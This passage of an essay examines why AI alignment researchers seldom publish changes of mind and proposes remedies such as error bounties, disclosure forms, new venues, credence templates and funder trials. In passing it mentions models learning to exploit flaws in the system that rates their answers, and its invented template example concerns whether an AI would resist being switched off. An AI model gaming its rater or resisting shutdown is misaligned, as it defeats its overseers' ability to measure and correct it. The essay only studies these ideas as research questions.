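| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |

Coefficient Giving accounted for 82% of what these four gave in 2025, and would account for 59% in 2026 if the estimates are right. Another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, devoted about 86% of its 2025 round to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

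We can only guess how this concentration affects changes of mind. A researcher who disowns the strategy that a grant paid for has few other places to apply. The funder's staff may have staked their reputations on that strategy, like the managers in Halac and Kremer's model. But a large funder also employs people who can read a researcher's reasons and compare them with those of other grantees, and it has an interest in learning that a strategy doesn't work before it spends another $10 million. No study seems to have checked whether grantees who publish disappointing reassessments get more or less money afterwards.

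The effect of working at an AI company is even harder to assess. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published discouraging results about a tool it had promoted, so at least one company has allowed a public change of course. Nobody outside the companies knows how many such papers managers have delayed or blocked, if any. If employers can prevent publication, readers can infer little about an employee from their silence. Readers may also consider whether a change of mind suits the employer. An employee who decides that the company's models are safer than they had thought will face more suspicion than one who decides the opposite, because the second had more to lose by speaking.

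Alignment is also a small field where many people know each other, at least by reputation, which could help or hurt a researcher who admits a mistake. In the least favorable case above, readers who think a colleague is 90% likely to be careful should lower that only to 82% after an admission, while their estimate for a newcomer should fall from 50% to 33%. A close-knit field may therefore protect its established members. Colleagues may also have heard a researcher's doubts in conversation, which makes silence in print look more like evasion. But a researcher's co-authors, reviewers and future employers may all come from the same few hundred people. In the loss-of-confidence survey, a third of the scientists who had not made their doubts public worried about hurting their co-authors' feelings, and this worry may be stronger in a field where co-authors are harder to avoid afterwards.

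Forum readers can reward a change of mind within hours, as they did when Redwood published its reassessment, but it is less clear what they are rewarding. A LessWrong discussion, *Tal Yarkoni*, offers a little evidence. It concerns an essay, *No, it's not The Incentives—it's you* (Yarkoni, 2018), that criticized scientists who blame the system for their own bad practices. One user, whom another calls Rohin, thought the essay's arguments were poor and guessed at why people had upvoted it anyway. Two of his four guesses were that it agreed with what readers already believed, one about academia and the other about principles.

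Another user in the same discussion had ranked "epistemics", meaning how well people and institutions form beliefs, among the five most important causes, and now thought it might be the most important. LessWrong is a forum devoted to clear thinking, so the change brought the user closer to what its members already valued. The user gave detailed reasons and remained unsure about several related claims, and nothing suggests that the change was insincere. But a reader who saw only the conclusion could not have told whether arguments or the forum's culture had changed the user's mind.

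Finally, alignment researchers take part in policy disputes, where opponents can quote their retractions. How often this happens and how much it hurts them are unknown, but the model suggests why it could. Colleagues may know that careful researchers disclose far more of their errors, and so raise their estimate that an author is careful to 75%. Legislators and journalists who don't know this may assume that all researchers disclose errors at the same rate, and lower their estimate to 33%. A camp that often corrects itself would also give its opponents more retractions to quote than a camp that never does, even if it made fewer errors.

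Ebersole and colleagues found that criticizing a failed replication damaged a scientist's reputation, but suggested that such criticism might do no harm, or even help, if the replicators were ideologically opposed to the finding. Each side in a policy dispute usually sees the other as ideologically opposed, so a researcher who concedes a point may lose more among allies than they gain from anyone else.

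### If admissions earn rewards

One response is to praise people who admit error, as forum readers and the organizers of the Loss-of-Confidence Project have done. If the praise works, careless researchers will admit more errors too. In the most favorable row of the first table, careless researchers disclosed 10% of their errors. If that rose to 30% while careful researchers stayed at 60%, an admission would no longer indicate whether a researcher was careful, and at 50% it would suggest carelessness. Similarly, the consistency of estimators who hoped to be chosen stopped indicating skill once it was rewarded.

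Researchers may also choose which errors to admit. Kellogg Insight's *Managing Managers' Reputations* describes research by Beyer and Dye on company managers who learn bad news privately. Beyer and Dye first expected a self-interested manager to disclose any news above a certain cutoff and withhold anything worse, so a manager could seem more forthcoming by lowering the cutoff slightly. They later decided that this was too simple, partly because it treated managers as either always forthcoming or always strategic. But a researcher could still build a reputation for candor by admitting small mistakes while keeping a serious one private.

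If researchers were rewarded for publishing a change of mind, they would probably start with findings that had attracted little attention. In the survey of scientists, almost half of those who had kept quiet gave that lack of attention as a reason disclosure was unnecessary. Such findings are also the safest to disown, since few people built on them and few co-authors' careers depend on them. Other researchers would learn more from a reassessment of a paper they use.

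Rewards may also encourage people to revise their views toward whatever is popular. Li summarizes earlier work by Scharfstein and Stein on why people conform to those who have spoken before them. Smart people tend to receive the same information and so agree with each other, which makes agreement look like a sign of intelligence. Someone whose own evidence supports a different view may hide it to avoid standing out. A researcher who gives up an unpopular view can then win praise both for candor and for reaching the conclusion the audience thinks is right. Moving away from the majority takes the same candor but earns less approval. Over time, researchers could mistake the resulting agreement for progress.

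A reader can partly correct for this by asking what the author gave up. An admission that names a specific paper, explains what went wrong and requires the author to give something up is harder to fake than a statement that one has "updated". It still doesn't prove sincerity, since an author who changes camps may gain more from new allies than they lose among old ones.

### Whether incentives excuse silence

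Yarkoni, one of the organizers of the Loss-of-Confidence Project, would probably disagree with much of the reasoning above. He accepts that scientists face bad incentives but objects to treating those incentives as a justification, because people can excuse anything this way. The psychologist Diederik Stapel, who fabricated data for more than 50 papers, blamed the pressure to publish, and none of Yarkoni's colleagues accepted that excuse. Most scientists face the same pressure without inventing data, so they can evidently resist it when they think something is wrong.

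Yarkoni also points out that people who blame incentives rarely have data on them. They assume that the honest choice would damage their careers, but they don't count its benefits or ask how large the damage would be. He guesses that cutting corners might raise a student's chance of a permanent post at a research university from 7% to 11%, so the student would probably not get one either way. This objection has some force in alignment, where there is no evidence that anyone has lost a grant or a job by publishing a change of mind.

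He mainly criticized p-hacking and similar practices, but he also touched on silence about old papers when he discussed young scientists who promise to do better once they are secure. He could think of at least half a dozen who had told him this and none who had followed through. Tenure brings new reasons for delay, including students who need publications and the embarrassment of telling colleagues to distrust one's last 15 years of work. Veterans in Prendergast and Stole's model face a similar problem.

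In the LessWrong discussion, Rohin replied that Yarkoni had no data either. He thought that students who become professors might have raised their chances of doing so from 20% to 80% by following the incentives, which is also a guess. More fundamentally, he argued that the world contains too many bad incentives for anyone to resist them all, so people should choose a few to fight and go along with the rest. Another user agreed in general but made exceptions for institutions that exist to find the truth and those that handle very dangerous technologies. Alignment researchers arguably belong to both groups, so under this version of the argument they have less excuse than most people for going along with bad incentives.

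A commenter on Yarkoni's site pointed out that bad incentives can work by selection, without corrupting anyone. If people who hide their errors get slightly more of the jobs, they will eventually hold more of them, however many others behave well. Appeals to conscience can't fix this problem. Yarkoni's essay gives individuals good reasons to be honest but doesn't explain how honest people would remain in the field.

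In the loss-of-confidence survey, respondents who had stayed silent about their loss of confidence cited uncertainty far more often than fear for their reputations. Some had no suitable venue or did not know how to communicate the problem. Scolding people doesn't remove these practical obstacles. The LessWrong user who changed their mind about epistemics had spent about 12 hours in conversation and another 5 to 10 writing, and still did not feel close to finished. Rohrer and colleagues, who include Yarkoni, add that other scientists are less likely to see a correction as a real contribution than they are new research.

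Some of these obstacles are better reasons than others for an alignment researcher not to publish a change of mind. Lack of a venue is a weak reason, because a psychologist may have to negotiate with a journal for months, but anyone with a forum account can add a note to an old post in ten minutes. Uncertainty is a better reason, because reanalysis may never settle a doubt about an argument, but a researcher can still publish the doubt and say that it is unresolved.

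Yarkoni's position is also milder than his title suggests. Replying to a reader who thought he was putting the burden on junior scientists, he said that people who give in to bad incentives should take "some (not all)" of the responsibility. He compared them to a driver with a speeding ticket, who may have had a good reason to hurry but still chose to speed. How much responsibility people should take presumably depends on how much being honest would hurt them. One early-career reader wrote that their boss sometimes told them to p-hack and that they got into trouble for resisting. Rohin remarked that he was not looking for an academic job and had a good network, so incentives affected him less than they affect most academics. Some alignment researchers are in the early-career reader's position and others are in Rohin's, and those in Rohin's have a weaker case for waiting to publish a change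 of mind.

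## Practices that could make changes of mind easier to publish

Scientists in the loss-of-confidence survey gave six main reasons for keeping quiet. Reformers have tried or proposed a remedy for each, but few have measured whether their remedies lead to more admissions. Remedies that suit a faulty program also may not work for a faulty argument.

### Being unsure

An author who suspects an error but keeps putting off the reanalysis could let someone else check the paper. The psychologist Malte Elson and his colleagues at the University of Bern run a program that pays for such checks, called ERROR (Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research). It is modeled on the "bug bounties" that technology companies pay to people who find flaws in their software. Reviewers earn up to 1,000 Swiss francs for checking a paper, plus a bonus that grows with the seriousness of the errors, up to 2,500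 francs, according to Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors*. Authors get 250 francs for preparing files and answering questions, according to Elson, quoted in Slashdot's *Pay researchers to spot errors in published papers*. Checking a paper this way probably costs less than most replications.

Authors have to agree to the check, because often only they can supply the data and code. They also promise to act on the findings, and they receive compensation if the work proves reliable, according to the University of Bern's *ERROR*. This arrangement appeals most to authors who are confident in their work, since those with serious doubts have less to gain and more to fear. Pesquisa FAPESP reported that two of the first papers selected had authors who declined to take part.

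The first completed review went smoothly. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* describes how Russell Poldrack of Stanford University checked a 2018 paper by Jan Wessel of the University of Iowa on how people stop themselves from acting. Poldrack checked a tenth of the paper's survey of earlier studies. He found a coding mistake in a figure, some overlooked papers and some wrongly copied values. Wessel then had his trainees recheck the whole survey. They found more mistakes and made a few new ones, and Wessel calculated a 52% chance that he and a trainee had both made the same error somewhere without noticing. None of the errors Poldrack found affected the results, and the journal's editor saw no need for a correction.

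That was in May 2024, when another 12 reviews were under way. The program aims to cover more than 100 papers and runs until January 2028. *ERЯOR*, a later talk abstract by Elson, Hussey and colleagues, still listed the program's two main results as goals: estimates of how common errors are and whether finding them is worth the cost.

Alignment funders could pay for similar checks on widely used tests of AI models, if the companies gave reviewers access to the models and the scoring code. But reviewers can't check whether future systems will resist being switched off. An author who doubts a claim like that can publish the probability they give it and explain in advance what would change that probability. Christiano did much of this before the Olympiad results.

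Suppose a researcher is 70% confident that debate between AI systems will help people supervise systems much more capable than they are. She announces that she will drop to 40% if debate fails a large test with the strongest models by the end of 2028, and she thinks this failure is 30% likely. For her two possible future credences to average out at 70%, she should rise, if debate does not fail the test, to

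(0.70 − 0.30 × 0.40) / 0.70 = 0.83.

If she would rather stay at 70% in that case, one of her other numbers is wrong. Working this out in advance makes it harder for her to count a bad result against debate while treating a good one as uninformative.

The claim also has to be clear enough for someone else to judge. In *Position*, a paper on how machine learning handles its errors, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) repeat a complaint by the researcher Nicholas Carlini about InstaHide, a method for protecting private data. Carlini objected that its inventors called it private without defining privacy, so nobody could prove them wrong. In the debate example, the researcher would have to specify which test counts, what the judges know and how small a benefit amounts to failure.

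The author should also set a date for reporting whether her view has changed. Otherwise she can wait indefinitely while she is unsure, and readers will hear only about the changes she wants to advertise. Some people will miss the date, so a forum or funder that hosts such statements could send reminders and show which reports are overdue.

### Thinking it unnecessary

Authors who think nobody relies on a finding may be wrong, because readers often use parts of a paper that its authors considered minor. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI paper on summarizing text, which included a formula for how far a language model's behavior shifts when it writes several answers and keeps only the best. Other researchers used the formula to study how models learn to exploit flaws in the system that rates their answers. The formula later turned out to give only a loose upper limit on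 the shift. As far as Schaeffer and colleagues know, nobody has checked how the correct value would change the earlier results.

Rebecca Willén suggests adding a retroactive disclosure statement to every article, including those with no known problem. According to Rohrer and colleagues, a platform called Curate Science was building a structured form for this, in which authors could list outcomes they had measured or conditions they had run but left out of the paper. If everyone fills in the form, doing so no longer suggests that an author did something wrong. Authors also don't have to decide whether a detail is important enough to announce, and the original paper stays unchanged.

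One of ERROR's founders, Ruben Arslan, keeps a public list of his own mistakes and offers a personal bug bounty. He had previously tried an anonymous form for reporting errors. He writes in *Bug Bounty Program* that the form brought in "one measly submission", though it was a good one and led to a published correction. His experience suggests that inviting criticism isn't enough to make people look for errors, which may be why he began offering a bounty.

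A disclosure form for alignment would need different questions for different kinds of claims. Researchers who tested a model could list the prompts they tried, any models they left out and any scoring rules they changed after seeing results, while those who made an argument could list the premises they no longer accept. The forms would also collect many trivial admissions, so readers would need a way to sort the admissions by how much later work depends on the claim each one affects.

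### Co-authors' feelings

Wessel avoided this problem by choosing a paper he had written alone. He told The Transmitter that he didn't want to ask a former student who had no permanent job to let someone check their joint work for errors. Few researchers can follow his example, since most papers have several authors.

The loss-of-confidence statements are a more practical model because one author could sign a statement about a paper written by several. Yarkoni, for instance, wrote alone about an article with three co-authors. Willén criticized her own coding of the offenders' accounts and noted that the second coder, who did not know which accounts were true, had reached different conclusions. A statement limited to the signer's own decisions does not require co-authors to agree with it, and it makes clear which problems were not theirs. Co-authors should still see the statement before it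 is published and be able to add a reply.

If authors have nowhere to publish such a statement, a disagreement between them can be almost impossible to find. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a 2014 paper, with nearly 14,000 citations, that introduced Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as lists of numbers. One of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results could not be reproduced, but readers can learn this only by piecing together comments scattered across the internet.

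Alignment papers from AI companies may have dozens of authors, some of whom later move to a competitor. The companies could agree in advance to let any author attach a signed note to a joint paper after showing the note to the co-authors. Such a note would be less drastic than a retraction and would not need everyone's consent.

### No suitable venue

A psychologist who wants to disown a result usually has to go through a journal, and many journals follow advice from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE). COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025) list honest error as a possible cause of unreliable work and say that retraction is meant to correct the literature, "not to punish the authors". The editor decides whether to retract. COPE also issued separate advice on expressions of concern, which editors use to warn readers about a paper while its problems remain unresolved.

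COPE's new retraction guidelines put more emphasis on speed and openness. An editor convinced that a paper is unreliable should not wait for uncooperative authors or a university investigation, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. If the process will take several months, the editor should publish an expression of concern in the meantime. Retraction notices should explain the problem and be free to read. Andrew Grey, a critic of slow journals, welcomed much of this but thought "as soon as possible" was too vague. COPE introduced a new code of conduct in 2026. Its executive officer, interviewed in The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Guidance from COPE* (2026), still quoted the retraction advice and stressed that COPE is not a regulator.

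An author's admission of p-hacking doesn't fit neatly into the existing categories of correction, retraction and expression of concern. According to Science Editor's summary, *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*, a correction is for small errors that leave the conclusions intact, and a retraction requires clear evidence that the findings are unreliable or that someone committed misconduct. Admitting to p-hacking weakens the conclusion without showing that it is false. An expression of concern comes closest, but it is the editor's warning about the authors. Rohrer and colleagues mention "authorial expression of concern" as a possible label for a warning that authors issue themselves.

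Labels don't give authors credit for the work. Rohrer suggests that if employers keep counting publications, journals should accept authors' critical commentaries on their own work as a type of article. The Loss-of-Confidence Project offered contributors co-authorship of its article but received only 13 statements. Credit alone is evidently not enough, although the project might have received fewer statements without it.

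A more radical change would let authors update the article itself. The physics journals in the *Living Reviews* series already allow this for review articles. As Rohrer and colleagues describe the idea, journals would archive each earlier version, and authors could publish a new one without a retraction. Readers who followed an old citation would arrive at the current text. Databases such as PubMed could also link papers to authors' later statements, so that people who never visit the journal's website would see them.

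Machine-learning researchers have fewer official ways to correct a paper than psychologists do, because they publish mainly at conferences. A conference has no permanent editors who can remove a flawed paper, and most offer no way to attach a correction, according to Schaeffer and colleagues. They propose a "Refutations and Critiques" track at the main conferences, where researchers could criticize their own papers as well as other people's. Reviewers would judge whether a submission was rigorous, constructive and important. The original authors could respond, and the conference would link the critique to the paper it criticizes. NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, similarly created a separate track for datasets because its usual review standards didn't suit them.

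Schaeffer and colleagues take seriously the risks that the track could attract petty attacks or refutations that are themselves wrong. They mention a team that published a refutation of another group's defense against attacks on image classifiers, then found errors in its own experiments and had to revise its claims. They want conferences to pilot the track first.

Researchers with negative results or second thoughts do have some existing venues:

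| Venue | What it accepts | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| ML Retrospectives, workshops held in 2020 | Authors' reflections on their own papers, including corrections | Tied to particular conferences |
| Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge | Attempts to reproduce published results | Less visible than the main conferences |
| *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal | Reproducibility studies, with a special certificate | One author had to argue hard with indifferent reviewers |
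| Public comments on submissions to ICLR, a conference | Criticism of a paper under review | Few people read them, and no independent expert checks them |

Only the retrospectives were designed for people writing about their own work. Even a critique in a respected outlet can get little attention. Schaeffer and colleagues cite one in the online journal *Distill* that has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticized.

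The proposed track would suit alignment researchers who find that a published method doesn't work. It would help less with arguments, many of which first appeared on forums rather than at conferences. Its reviewers would also want strong evidence, which someone who has only become less sure of a premise doesn't have. The forums are a better venue for these authors. Forum operators could add a field for the author's current view at the top of each old post and notify people who had linked to the post.

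### Not knowing how to say it

Many authors would find a statement easier to write if they had a model to follow. The psychologists' statements are short, and in some of the best the author specifies what he or she still believes. Chabris wrote of his claims about chess masters, "These claims may be true, but not because of our experiment." Willén listed the faults in her study of criminals' lies and then named one finding she thought worth trying to replicate. Both told readers how far to extend their doubts. This matters because Rohrer and colleagues found that authors may fear that correcting one part of a study will discredit all of it.

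A statement about a conceptual argument needs a few more parts. In the invented example below, a researcher revises a claim she made in a forum post.

| Part of the statement | Example |
|---|---|
| Original claim (2021) | An AI system able to run a company would try to stop people from switching it off |
| Credence | 80% in 2021, 45% now |
| Reason for the change | She assumed without evidence that such a system would pursue a long-term goal. She now thinks this 35% likely, not 85%, because systems that handle many short tasks might run a company just as well |
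| What still stands | A system that did have a long-term goal would probably resist (90%), since it could not reach the goal once it was off |
| Later work that relied on the claim | Her 2022 forecast of serious harm used the 80% figure and needs recalculating. Her proposed test for resistance to shutdown does not depend on it |
| What would change her mind | If leading systems keep goals of their own for weeks by the end of 2028, she will rise to 70%. She thinks this 40% likely. Otherwise she will fall to 28% |
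| Review date | January 2029 |

She has changed her mind about only one premise. In both years she gave a system without a long-term goal a 20% chance of resisting for other reasons. Her old credence was 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.20, or about 80%, and her new one is 0.35 × 0.90 + 0.65 × 0.20, or about 45%. Readers who disagree about the premise can use their own number, without deferring to her or guessing whether she has just adopted her colleagues' opinion. Someone who thinks long-term goals are 60% likely and accepts the rest gets 62%.

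The row on later work may be the most useful to other researchers and the easiest to leave out. If her 2022 forecast multiplied the 80% by a 25% chance that resistance would lead to serious harm, it gave a risk of 20%, and the same calculation now gives 11%. Anyone who quoted the forecast needs to know this but might never look at the original post. She can trace her later work more easily than they can, though she will miss people who used the argument without citing it.

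Since nobody can measure the chance that a future system will have long-term goals, an alignment researcher could give a range instead of a single probability, or write only that a premise she once thought very likely now seems less likely than not. Even if she gives no numbers, she should identify the premise she changed her mind about, because readers can't check a statement like "I have updated toward optimism."

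### Fear of how it will look

Retractions that authors request themselves might carry less stigma if they had a different name. Rohrer and colleagues mention "voluntary withdrawal", so that readers don't take these retractions for fraud. The label would work only if readers trusted it, and an author who knows that someone else is about to expose a problem could rush to withdraw the paper to get the kinder label. Notices should therefore also state who found the problem. COPE already allows editors to name the person who raised concerns, with that person's permission.

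Another remedy is to honor people who correct themselves. In August 2026, The Center for Scientific Integrity (2026), the parent organization of Retraction Watch, announced the first winners of its Ctrl-Z Award, named after the keyboard shortcut for "undo". The junior winner, Alyssa Smith, found a small mathematical mistake in her paper on attention in social media six months after it came out. While fixing it, she discovered a fatal error in the code that had collected the data. A new analysis supported the original conclusions, but the changes were so extensive that the paper had to be retracted. Smith was finishing her PhD and looking for a job at the time, and is now an assistant professor.

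The senior winner, Kate Laskowski, investigated data from a collaborator and found irregularities. She publicly announced the first of three retractions and expected them to end her career, but colleagues supported her. She is now an associate professor at the University of California, Davis.

These outcomes should reassure other scientists a little, but they do not show what usually happens, because a prize committee is unlikely to hear of a student who retracted a paper and then left research. Smith also found the experience isolating. Her first instinct was to let as few people as possible know, and she wished she could talk to someone who had retracted their own paper. A list of volunteers willing to talk to researchers in her position would cost almost nothing. In alignment, it could include people who have disowned an argument as well as those who have corrected a result.

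Laboratories can also make it routine to admit errors internally before anything becomes public. Members of Poldrack's group present their errors to one another and discuss, without blame, how to prevent more. Junior researchers who have seen their supervisor do this may find it easier to speak up about a published paper. An alignment organization could do the same with failed predictions and abandoned arguments, though its members would also need to know that it would let them publish their conclusions.

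Funders and employers are in the best position to reduce the fear, because they make the decisions people are afraid of. The tasks of one US National Academies committee included identifying incentives for self-correction, but the Academies temporarily paused publication of its report, *Maintaining the Reliability of the Scientific Record*, in November 2026. An alignment funder could act sooner by promising that a published reassessment will not count against a grant renewal, and by paying for the weeks it takes to write one.

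### Judging a trial

A funder and a forum could test several of these practices together. They could list influential papers and posts, choose half at random, and invite the people who wrote those to submit a statement, offering payment, a template and a permanent link. If the invited authors published many more statements than the others, the invitation would be the likely reason. An open call would not allow this comparison, since the people who answered might have spoken up anyway.

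The number of statements is the easiest result to measure, but also the easiest to inflate. Before the trial begins, the organizers could ask independent readers to rate how much other work depends on each paper or post. Two statements about arguments that people still use would then count for more than twenty about forgotten posts.

They should also record how senior the authors are. Most of the psychologists who submitted statements appear to have been well established, and a trial that attracted only famous researchers would do little to help people who depend on a supervisor's reference. A separate category for junior scientists, like the Ctrl-Z Award's, is one way to reach them.

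The organizers could check whether readers notice a statement by following new citations and links for two or three years and counting how many mention it or lead to the corrected version. A rough benchmark is the study in which only 12% of citations acknowledged a failed replication. If a prominent link at the top of a post did no better, researchers would have less reason to spend time on statements.

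Effects on funding and hiring would be much harder to detect. If half of junior researchers normally found a post within two years, and publishing a statement cut this to 35%, the organizers would need about 170 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 20 in each group, the gap would have to be nearly 40 percentage points for the same chance. Authors who choose to publish may also have more secure careers than those who don't, which would make the practice look safer than it is.

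Because alignment has few funders, Coefficient Giving alone could compare how often applicants with and without a published reassessment win grants, adjusting for seniority and earlier record. It could publish the results each year, including any evidence that its own staff were penalizing candor.
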